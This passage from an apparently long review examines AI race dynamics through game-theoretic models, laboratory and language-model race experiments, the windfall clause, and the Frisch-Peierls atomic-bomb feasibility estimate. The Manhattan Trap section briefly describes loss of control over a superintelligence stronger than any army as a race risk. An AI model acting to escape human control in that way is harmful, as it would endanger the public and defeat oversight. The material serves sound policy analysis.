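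*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Its model has only two players, who each choose once, and it takes the harm from unaligned superintelligence as given. The paper acknowledges that a series of moves would be more realistic. That matters because a state that could watch its rival and respond might be more willing to wait, or might panic at the first sign that its rival was speeding up.

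Levin and Maas's assumption that only a few of the richest states could afford a sprint has already failed. They estimated that a sprint would cost about $80 billion a year, based on the share of American GDP that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme took at their peak. Four technology companies planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, about nine times as much, though only part of it was for frontier AI. States may now be more likely to enter by sponsoring companies than by building their own laboratories.

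### How belief and investment feed each other

In 2020, Levin and Maas noted that AI laboratories lacked even multibillion-dollar annual budgets, and took this as evidence that a short, intensive effort could not yet produce AGI. They wrote that a laboratory that suddenly attracted far more money had probably found a productive use for it. By that test, the spending of 2026 is evidence that there is now a route to AGI.

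Investment in a method is weaker evidence that it will work if investors have been treating one another's investments as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a method will lead to general superhuman AI, and that each backer with its own evidence should double the odds. Four such backers would raise the probability to 80%. If three of the four had only copied the other, it should rise to 33%. The two cases look the same from outside, so an observer needs to know why each backer invested as well as how much.

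Investors' expectations of success can also be self-fulfilling. Money pays for compute and researchers, who produce better systems, which attract more investment. If a project has a 10% chance of success on its present budget and a 30% chance on a much larger one, investors who expect 10% and leave the budget alone are right, and so are investors who expect 30% and fund the larger budget. But this happens only if lack of money is what limits the project. If it lacks an idea, more money may improve its scores on tasks that a computer can mark, and so attract more investment, without bringing general superhuman AI much closer.

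The process can also run in reverse. After the five failed years in the earlier example, the developer thought its method had a 25% chance of being feasible. Suppose its sponsors then cut its budget so much that even a feasible method would have only a 5% chance of success each year. Five more years without success should lower the estimate only to 20%, whereas at full funding they would have lowered it to 10%. A sponsor that forgets about the cut will lower its estimate too much and may end the project. If other sponsors do the same, a feasible approach can stay abandoned for decades, because nobody is doing the work that would show it is feasible.

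## Models of how competing developers treat safety

Developers in a race must each decide how much speed to give up for safety. Formal models of this choice differ on whether developers become more careful when a disaster would be worse. The answer depends largely on whether developers can see what their rivals are doing and respond in time.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first true AI and assumes that this AI will be extremely powerful. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

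A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. With no enmity, a team doesn't care who wins. With an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, both teams know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the other team can only overtake it by choosing a level below *s* − 0.2. It would then win, with an expected payoff of just under *s* − 0.2. If it let the leader win, it would expect 0.5*s*. So it has no reason to overtake as long as

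*s* − 0.2 ≤ 0.5*s*, or *s* ≤ 0.4

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. In general, a leader that is ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is lower. If enmity rose to 1 in the example, the risk would be 80%. If it fell to 0.2, the leader could be completely safe without losing. Doubling the lead would cut the risk from 60% to 20%.

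Armstrong and colleagues compare this with cases where the teams know less. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, their formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In a 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that doesn't know where it stands only slightly improves its chance of winning by cutting safety a little. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues thought that real developers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Developers can now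 compare their systems on public tests, so they have probably lost some of the safety that came from ignorance.

It is less clear whether teams that know their own capabilities should also know one another's. This extra knowledge makes the race safer in the table's cases, but with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, it raises the risk for two teams from 33% to 42%.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous too, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With a maximum capability of 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

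Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could share technology, agree on common aims or merge. Merging would reduce enmity and the number of teams. But each team in their model chooses its safety level only once, so it can't promise to stay careful as long as its rivals do.

### When the danger cancels out

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a draft from May 2026, is more pessimistic. It models two states that could deploy AGI. Tan uses "AGI" to mean a system that far surpasses people, so it would count as general superhuman AI. The first state to deploy has an expected loss from catastrophe of (1 − π)*D*, where π is again the probability that the AGI is aligned and *D* is each state's loss if a catastrophe happens.

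The second state has the same expected loss, so the loss cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. If the AGI is worth *V*, deployment costs *I* and the second state gets a share *S* of the prize, the advantage of going first is (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*, however large *D* is.

For example, suppose the AGI would be worth $1 trillion and has an 80% chance of being aligned, deployment costs $200 billion, the second state gets nothing, and a catastrophe would cost each state $10 trillion. The first state expects to lose $1.4 trillion and the second expects to lose $2 trillion, so each would rather go first. If a catastrophe would instead cost each state $20 trillion, the expected losses are $3.4 trillion and $4 trillion, so going first is still better by $600 billion.

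Tan calls the range of prizes for which a state would deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from $250 billion to $2.75 trillion. Doubling the cost of a catastrophe raises the top of the range to $5.25 trillion and leaves the bottom unchanged. So a worse catastrophe deters no one, and a larger share of deployments are made at an expected loss.

This result depends on each state being sure that its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system if it waits. If the rival might also wait, waiting might avoid a catastrophe. In the example, a state should then deploy only if it is more than 70% sure that its rival would deploy if it waited, or more than 85% sure if a catastrophe would cost $20 trillion. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters unless each state is sure that the other will deploy.

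Greater danger can speed up the race if each state thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a state believes that its own AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 70% chance. If it thinks deploying first would reduce the expected cost of a catastrophe by $1 trillion, it would want to do so even if the AGI had no other benefit. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium". It grows with *D*, the cost of a catastrophe, so the states that worry most about one may be the most eager to win.

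Tan's remedies make deploying first less attractive. One is a liability that only the first state to deploy would face. If it owed an extra 2*D* after a catastrophe, it would deploy only when the two states together expected to gain. In the example, that liability would be $20 trillion, which nobody could collect after a real catastrophe. Tan therefore wants developers to put up collateral in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Because they would lose it whether or not a catastrophe followed, $4 trillion would be enough. Even that is far more than any developer could pay, but a smaller sum would still raise the threshold for deployment somewhat.

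The other remedy is for the state that finishes first to share the prize with its rival. It would have to give up about 48% to have the same effect as the full liability. At 50%, neither state would gain anything by being first.

Tan doubts the common expectation that a limited AI disaster would make governments more cautious, because the advantage of going first would not change if the disaster only convinced both states that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. To make them more cautious, the disaster would have to lead to something like liability or prize-sharing.

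### Racing and pacing

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down. Soon after, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* whether firms that only want profit might slow down without government help. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, improves at a fixed speed *g*, measured as a fraction of a firm's top speed.

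In this model, there is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays within what safety can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could happen at any time, and its likelihood never falls, and usually rises, as the gap between capability and what safety can handle grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. Reaching AGI has no special effect in the model.

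Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under *racing*, a firm always goes at top speed. Under *pacing*, a firm that is behind goes at top speed until it catches up, while the leader may stop and wait for safety or its rival to catch up. If the firms are level with each other and with safety, they advance together as fast as safety does.

If both firms pace, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) a year. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but they might lose everything. The "effective hazard" λ is the constant yearly rate of disaster that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. If *r* is the rate at which firms discount future profits, the values of the two strategies, relative to current profits, are:

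- **Pacing:** 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))
- **Racing:** 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

With *g* = 0.6 and α − β = 0.05 a year, the threshold is 0.4 × 0.05, or 2% a year. Racing firms' profits grow by 5% a year and pacing firms' by 3%, so pacing is worthwhile once the hazard offsets the two-point difference in growth. A constant hazard of 2% a year means about an 18% chance of disaster within ten years, so racing may be profitable despite considerable danger.

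Pacing can be better for both firms without being what they do. A firm whose rival will race anyway compares racing with falling behind, and falling behind costs it more growth. The second threshold is therefore (1 − *g*)α. If α is 0.15 and β is 0.10, this is 6% a year, which gives three regions:

- **Below 2%,** the firms race. Neither would keep pacing, because it could earn more by racing whatever the other did.
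- **From 2% to 6%,** either outcome is stable. Both firms prefer pacing when the hazard is above 2%, but a firm that expects its rival to race should race too.
- **Above 6%,** pacing is still stable, but both firms racing regardless is not. A leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

In the middle region, a leader that slows down alone gives up its lead for a short period of safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then races earns about 1.5% less than one that never slows. Firms can sustain pacing in this region by threatening to race forever if either breaks the arrangement.

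Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier. If *g* rises to 0.8, the thresholds fall to 1% and 3%, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the speed of safety. If the risk rises as the race goes on, pacing is also easier when firms care more about future profits.

Firms that would keep development in step with safety from a safe starting point may not slow down once safety has fallen far behind. Existing systems would stay dangerous during a pause, and safety might take years to catch up, so the leader may prefer to keep its lead and accept the risk. An agreement to slow down is therefore more likely to hold if firms make it before the gap grows large.

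### What developers should know about each other

An agreement to pace also depends on firms noticing when another firm breaks it. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between a firm developing a capability and its rival seeing it. A firm can race in secret during the delay and keep the lead it gains, even if its rival then starts racing.

Suppose the firms have the growth rates above and discount future profits at 12% a year. If the hazard is a constant 2.2% a year, just above the lower threshold, pacing holds only if the delay is shorter than about seven months. At 3%, the delay can be as long as three years. Below 2%, no amount of openness would help, and above 6%, pacing is possible however long the delay.

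METR found unreleased models at Anthropic, which shows that such delays occur. Outside evaluators working at each company could shorten them if they were allowed to tell its rivals how far it had got.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that ignorance is safest. But their teams choose once and can use information only to judge how much risk they need to take to win, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to check that a rival is keeping its word. A single inspection could serve both purposes. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while both states are far from AGI, but to cause a rush near the end, when a state learns that its rival is about to win. He would therefore combine monitoring with prize-sharing.

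### Why the models disagree about danger

A disaster hurts both sides equally in Tan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, but the risk of one restrains only Fudenberg and Koh's firms. This is because they can hold the risk at zero by pacing together, and they have continuing profits to protect, even when they are behind. They can also change speed if a rival does. Tan's states, by contrast, each make one irreversible decision and assume that the other will deploy, and second place is worth almost nothing.

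*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose either a baseline pace or a faster, riskier one. It defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The first country to reach AGI gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra risk.

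For example, suppose first place is worth $3 trillion and second place $1 trillion, and a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a 30% chance of being first. The table gives a country's expected payoff, in trillions of dollars, for two values of *c*:

| Its choice | Its rival's choice | Cost of $0.2 trillion | Cost of $0.6 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 2.0 | 2.0 |
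| Accelerate | Baseline | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Baseline | Accelerate | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Accelerate | Accelerate | 1.8 | 1.4 |

If the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by $0.4 trillion in both columns. The country pays for the risk whatever it does, so the cost cancels out, as it does for Tan. If the rival keeps to the baseline, the cost matters. Accelerating then pays only when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

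The left-hand side is $0.4 trillion here. If the cost is $0.2 trillion, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is $0.6 trillion, they are in a coordination game, where each keeps to the baseline if it trusts the other to do the same. The coordination game is much like Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

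Abraham and colleagues also let the race last many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. Until AGI arrives, the countries earn money from ordinary AI. Suppose each country has to choose one pace and stick to it. With the lower cost and a 10% chance of AGI per round, the baseline is stable only if it earns a country at least $22 billion more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the baseline has to earn at least $200 billion more per round.

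The higher cost reverses the effect. The baseline is then stable even if it earns up to $22 billion less per round, or $200 billion less if the chance of AGI is 50%. A belief that AGI is close therefore strengthens whichever consideration already weighs more, the advantage of being first or the danger, so evidence of feasibility does not always make countries race harder.

### The windfall clause

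A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to give away much of their profit if it becomes extremely large. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add this clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model to see whether it would make developers more careful. They explain that O'Keefe and colleagues first proposed the clause mainly for fairness. The paper is about "transformative" AI, which is powerful enough to change most of society irreversibly and may or may not be general superhuman AI.

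In the earlier example with two teams, the leader could afford a safety level of only 0.4. Suppose both teams now promise to give half of the prize to good causes, and each values the donated money at 80% of what it would be worth to the team itself. Losing is now less bad for the second team, because it cares about the causes, and winning is less good. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to 0.72 without being overtaken:

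| | No clause | Half of the prize donated |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of disaster | 60% | 28% |
| Leader's expected payoff | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Second team's expected payoff | 0.20 | 0.47 |

Both teams gain even though the winner keeps less, because the race is much more likely to produce a prize. Bova and colleagues find that, under a wide range of conditions, firms gain from a clause that requires the winner to give up part of the prize, and that they have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous.

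But a firm might prefer to let others sign the clause, since it would benefit from their caution anyway. Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor joins. Making the winner pay is harder, because a company that controlled the most powerful technology in the world might be able to obstruct any court that tried to enforce its promise. Bova and colleagues show that firms would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead, but this result doesn't cover a winner that no longer needs anyone's cooperation after the race ends.

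Tan recommends a windfall clause, under which the winner donates profits to good causes, as a way of sharing the prize with the runner-up. But a dollar donated to a cause that both sides value equally narrows the gap between them by only one dollar, while a dollar paid directly to the rival narrows it by two. In Tan's example, the winner would have to donate about 95% of the prize to achieve the same effect as paying its rival 48%. A state that wants military dominance may also have no profits to donate.

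### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, criticise the idea that the United States should race to build superintelligence, as it once raced to build the atomic bomb. They use the word much as Bostrom does. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and act rationally. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and reply that they make a race extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

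- **War.** If a rival's project would leave a nuclear power defenceless, that power has a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. If it can steal the technology instead, the leader loses its advantage.
- **Loss of control.** A gradual improvement would give others time to catch up, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap. That would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system, which would be stronger than any army.
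- **Concentration of power.** Whoever controlled such a system could also dominate their own country. An American victory might therefore end the democracy that it was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", which has the same structure as Abraham and colleagues' coordination game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if neither builds superintelligence and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. Even inspections that miss a lot could give a state that much confidence.

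The 11% threshold comes from illustrative payoffs, and it rises quickly if the outcome where neither state builds superintelligence is worth less. If that outcome were worth only 3 to each state, a state would have to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back. If it were worth less than 2, the states would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of confidence would be enough.

Katzke and Futerman also show how a rational state could choose to build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If it considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. If inspections reduced the 20% to 5%, it would hold back. Their argument therefore supports an agreement that both states can verify, but gives neither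 a reason to stop alone.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about checking because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites could see, and because it would look different from ordinary commercial AI. The first claim has proved more accurate than the second. The largest data centres now serve ordinary customers as well as training frontier models, so an inspector who found one would still have to learn what was running inside. Katzke and Futerman also warn that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

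### Numbers that nobody has measured

Researchers chose the numbers in these models to explore their consequences. None of the models measures how likely a disaster is, how much a company or state would dislike losing, or how much it has to slow down to reduce risk by a given amount.

Fudenberg and Koh's *g* is especially important and hard to estimate. METR could use test scores to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving, but there is no similar measure of progress on safety. In the example above, suppose AI doubled the firms' top speed and did nothing for safety. Racing would then increase profits by 10% a year while pacing still increased them by 3%, so the lower threshold would rise from 2% to 7%. The hazard might rise too, since the firms' AI would get ahead of safety sooner. Whether the firms would be more or less likely to race depends on whether the threshold or the hazard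 rose more.

The models also mostly assume that competitors agree about the danger, but AI researchers disagree about it. Suppose one firm thinks the hazard is 1% and the other thinks it is 4%. The first will race. The second would prefer that both slow down, but it will race too, because the first is racing and 4% is below the 6% at which slowing down alone would be worthwhile.

Some assumptions make the models too pessimistic. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Executives who also care about the people it would kill should be willing to slow down at a lower risk. The models also treat each company or state as a single, self-funded decision-maker. Real developers have staff who can refuse to do the work and sponsors who can refuse to pay for it.

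## Laboratory experiments on entry and racing

Experiments can test the economic models' assumption that people weigh odds, prizes and rivals correctly. The best-known experiment on entry found that people crowd into contests of skill, and a recent one on racing found that players tend to copy a rival's risk-taking.

### Why too many people enter

Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, had groups of volunteers decide simultaneously whether to enter a market. The experimenters first announced the market's capacity, the number of entrants who could make money. Entrants ranked within the capacity shared $50, with higher ranks getting more, and every other entrant lost $10. With a capacity of four, the entrants as a group would make $20 if seven entered, break even if nine did, and lose $20 if eleven did.

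Participants were ranked at random in some rounds and by their quiz scores in others. More people entered when skill counted, and each entrant beyond the capacity cost the group $10. *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry* (Cain, Moore and Haran, 2013) describes participants as expecting to make money themselves while other entrants lost it. Excess entry was greater among volunteers who had signed up knowing that skill would affect their earnings, apparently because they forgot that their rivals had signed up for the same reason.

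This mistake is different from overestimating feasibility, because a developer can judge correctly whether anyone will succeed and still overrate its own chance of winning. In the break-even example with room for five developers, ten would enter if each thought it was twice as likely to win as the average entrant. Their combined expected loss would be $100 billion.

The people who found AI laboratories are also self-selected, and they and their rivals all have good reason to think themselves talented. Evidence from real founders is consistent with the experiments. In *What Competition?* (2007), Moore, Oesch and Zietsma studied founders, professionals who had considered starting a firm but didn't, and participants in an entry experiment. All three groups based their decisions mainly on their own competence and paid relatively little attention to the competition.

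But a founder usually has to persuade a sponsor, who may rate the founder's talent lower than the founder does, and most of the money at risk belongs to someone else. Founders can also watch their rivals and withdraw later. Some want to influence how AI turns out and might enter even if they expect to lose money.

It is also unclear whether excess entry would appear when a task looks very hard. Cain and colleagues gave 160 people an easy quiz and a difficult one, then had each choose which to compete on, with a $90 prize for one and $45 for the other. Entrants got lottery tickets according to their rank, so about two thirds should have chosen the larger prize. Instead, 107 chose the easy quiz, and the size of its prize made little difference. Expected winnings averaged $2.52 for those who chose the easy quiz and $5.09 for those who chose the difficult one.

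People overestimated how well they had done relative to others on the easy quiz and underestimated it on the difficult one. So difficulty alone might leave a field with too few entrants. Those who do enter a hard field can still be overconfident, since people who think they are unusually good at it are the ones who enter. A difficult quiz also differs from a goal that may be impossible, because somebody always won the prize.

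### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do once they are in a race. They paired volunteers online and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Each then saw the other's choice.

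Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points in each round. Two players who both chose Safe got 1 point each, and two who both chose Unsafe got 2 each. If they chose differently, the one who chose Unsafe got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

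The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% risk. Tied players each faced their own risk, and losers faced none.

The average race should last nine rounds, which gives these expected earnings for players who never change their move:

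| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a 10% risk, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At the higher risks, a player choosing between these two strategies does best by matching the rival's choice, as in Abraham and colleagues' coordination game.

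Players could also switch between Safe and Unsafe. A single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a player who plays Safe once and Unsafe from then on stays half a step behind and never risks a setback. Coming second in this way earns about 17 points, more than twice what two Unsafe players get at the 90% maximum.

### What the race experiment found

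Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them publicly before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how often that person played Unsafe.

The results supported neither hypothesis. After the first round, people played Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. Their choice of gamble also did not predict how they played. The study was too small to detect a very slight effect of risk, but the results show no sign of a large one.

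Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% condition after seeing the early results. Participants in this condition played Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more than in either of the other conditions in direct comparisons. But they played months later, and about 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% condition. The difference was no longer significant after controlling for nationality and other characteristics.

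The paper's better-known findings are exploratory: Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after the preregistered tests had failed. They used 2,888 decisions by 338 participants to estimate what predicted an Unsafe move. Their fullest model gives these coefficients, where a positive number means that Unsafe was more likely:

| Predictor | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was Unsafe | 0.607 | 0.002 |
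| Each step ahead of the rival | −0.296 | 0.048 |
| Own first move was Unsafe | 0.217 | between 0.05 and 0.1 |
| Own last move was Unsafe | −0.193 | above 0.1 |

The first coefficient applies to someone who has just played Safe in a roughly level race. If their chance of playing Unsafe would otherwise be 50%, a rival's Unsafe move raises it to about 65%.

This is the more convincing of the two main findings, since it appears in every version of the model that includes the rival's last move. The association is weaker in a separate analysis that allows for some pairs being more inclined to play Unsafe throughout. The coefficient there is 0.282 (p = 0.057), enough to raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to only 57%. Rivals' moves weren't assigned at random, so the results can't establish that one player's Unsafe move caused the other's. An experiment using a computer opponent with randomised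 moves would settle that.

The evidence that falling behind encourages Unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players have just played Safe. When both have just played Unsafe, the model's other terms bring it to about +0.2, so the player who is ahead is, if anything, more likely to play Unsafe again. In a simpler model that estimates one effect for all situations, the coefficient is small, positive and not significant.

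Playing Unsafe puts people ahead, so those who like playing it will often be in the lead. This can hide any tendency for people to become more cautious when they lead. The rules also give a player who is well behind a reason to play Unsafe that real developers lack, because Unsafe pays more per round and a loser can't suffer a setback. A real company that comes second with a dangerous AI could still cause a disaster.

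Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players copy successful strategies, such as starting Safe and then repeating the rival's last move. In the model's main version, Unsafe play falls from nearly 100% at the 60% maximum to about 2% at the 90% maximum, but people showed no such drop. The model came close to their behaviour only when copying was weak and random changes of strategy were frequent, so the fit is little evidence that people were following those strategies.

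### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put language models through the same game. The title calls them "frontier" models, but five of the seven in the main comparison were small or fast versions. The table gives the share of Unsafe moves in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 17% |
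| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI) | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models (Google) | 73% to 83% |

The groups differed even more in how varied their play was. Pham and colleagues used a program to sort the races into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while all the Claude Opus 5 races fell into two. That model almost always played Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so it responded to risk far more sharply than people did. GPT-5-nano hardly responded to risk.

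Pham and colleagues gave some models a description of their company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very fond of risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most fond of risk raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's "attitude to risk" in this game may therefore be mostly a product of its prompt. Among people, measured taste for risk had almost no relation to how they played.

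It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues report a detailed comprehension test for only one, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model outside the main comparison. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a move would change the state of the race. The larger models may do much better, but a sensible-looking series of moves is not enough to show that a model has worked out the consequences.

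Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that adding competitors usually makes a race more dangerous. Pham and colleagues ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two small OpenAI models, and found no steady trend:

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

In these races, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%), but the pattern reversed when the prompt described a risk-loving executive. Pham and colleagues think the reversal probably occurred because playing Unsafe often had put the leaders ahead. There were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt. The results are poor evidence about how a larger number of real developers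 would behave.

### An experiment that varies feasibility

Players in the race experiment could earn a bonus of at most £5. They risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm competitors and the public. They also had no colleagues or sponsors to overrule them. Larger stakes might make people more careful, but a developer that bears only part of the harm has less reason to be careful than these players did.

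A more basic problem with using these experiments to study who tries to build general superhuman AI is that somebody could always win. Camerer and Lovallo's entrants knew that the market would pay out, and participants in the race knew that it could be won. The experiments therefore can't show how beliefs about feasibility change entry or risk-taking.

In *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, Deck and Kimbrough (2017) tested contests in which success might be impossible. They varied whether the first to succeed took the whole prize and whether contestants could see each other's results, and so learn from each other's failures. They found that contests with private results worked better under either prize rule, and that sharing the prize worked better still. One possible reason is that public failures discourage everyone at once, as in Malueg and Tsutsui's model. The experiment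 compared contest rules, so we still need one that holds the rules fixed and varies the odds that the goal can be reached.

Such a test could put people in groups of eight and let each pay a fee to compete for £24. A computer would first decide, with a probability known to everyone, whether the prize could be won at all. If it could, one entrant chosen at random would get it. If not, all the entrants would lose their fees. The break-even rule gives these predictions for people who care only about average earnings:

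| Chance that the prize can be won | Entry fee | Predicted entrants |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | £2 | 3 |
| 50% | £2 | 6 |
| 50% | £4 | 3 |

Comparing the first two rows would show how strongly people respond to feasibility. Predicted entry is the same in the first and third rows, so a difference in observed entry would suggest that people care about feasibility for its own sake, or react to it more strongly than to cost. With about 240 people per condition, each making one decision, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in entry a third as large as the one predicted between the first two rows.

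Real developers don't know the odds of success, so a second version should vary what people believe about them. The computer could draw the odds from a known range and show each group a few past attempts, picked at random from many made at those odds. Some groups would see more successes than others with the same true odds. The experimenters could pay people for accurate estimates of the odds, then check whether the groups that saw more successes were more confident and entered more often.

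Entrants could then play the race with the rules changed so that a disaster wipes out the earnings of the whole group, including those who stayed out. The experimenters could run the race with a large and a small prize for second place to test Abraham and colleagues' prediction that confidence in feasibility can make players either more reckless or more careful. They could also test whether a sponsor helps by giving some entrants a partner who has to approve the fee, and varying whether the partner sees the past attempts directly or only hears about them from the entrant.

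## Cases in which a judgment of feasibility decided who tried

During the Second World War, physicists in several countries knew an atomic bomb might be possible, and governments had to decide whether to pay for one before anyone had shown it would work. Britain and the United States went ahead, but Germany, where chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, did not.

### How small a bomb could be

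When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In early 1940, physicists had what seemed to be good reasons to think this chain reaction could not power a bomb. Natural uranium absorbs too many neutrons unless something such as water slows them down, and a reaction with slow neutrons takes so long that the uranium would expand and stop it early. The explosion would be no stronger than one from ordinary explosives.

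Frisch and Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists in Birmingham, described a way to avoid this problem in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the light isotope uranium-235, but in nearly pure uranium-235, fast neutrons would be enough to sustain a chain reaction. The number of neutrons grows with time *t* as e^(*t*/τ). They estimated τ at about 4 billionths of a second, compared with at least a ten-thousandth of a second for slow neutrons, so a large part of the energy would be released before the metal flew apart.

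Frisch and Peierls then worked out the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain the reaction. A sphere is large enough when fission produces neutrons as fast as they escape through the surface. They assumed that a neutron would travel 2.6 cm before hitting a nucleus, which gave a critical radius of 2.1 cm. A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams, and they suggested 1 kg for a bomb.

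The modern value for the critical mass is about 46 kg, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. Pearson's *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) explains that nobody had measured how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, and that Frisch and Peierls guessed much too high. Mass grows with the cube of the radius, so a radius about four times too small gave a mass 77 times too small.

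Frisch and Peierls admitted that the critical size was uncertain and that a larger one would make the bomb harder to build. But they feared that Germany was already building a bomb, since all the theoretical data were public. They knew of no effective shelter and thought the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a British one. They argued that Britain would be too late if it waited for proof, so it should start production at once even if it never meant to attack with the weapon.

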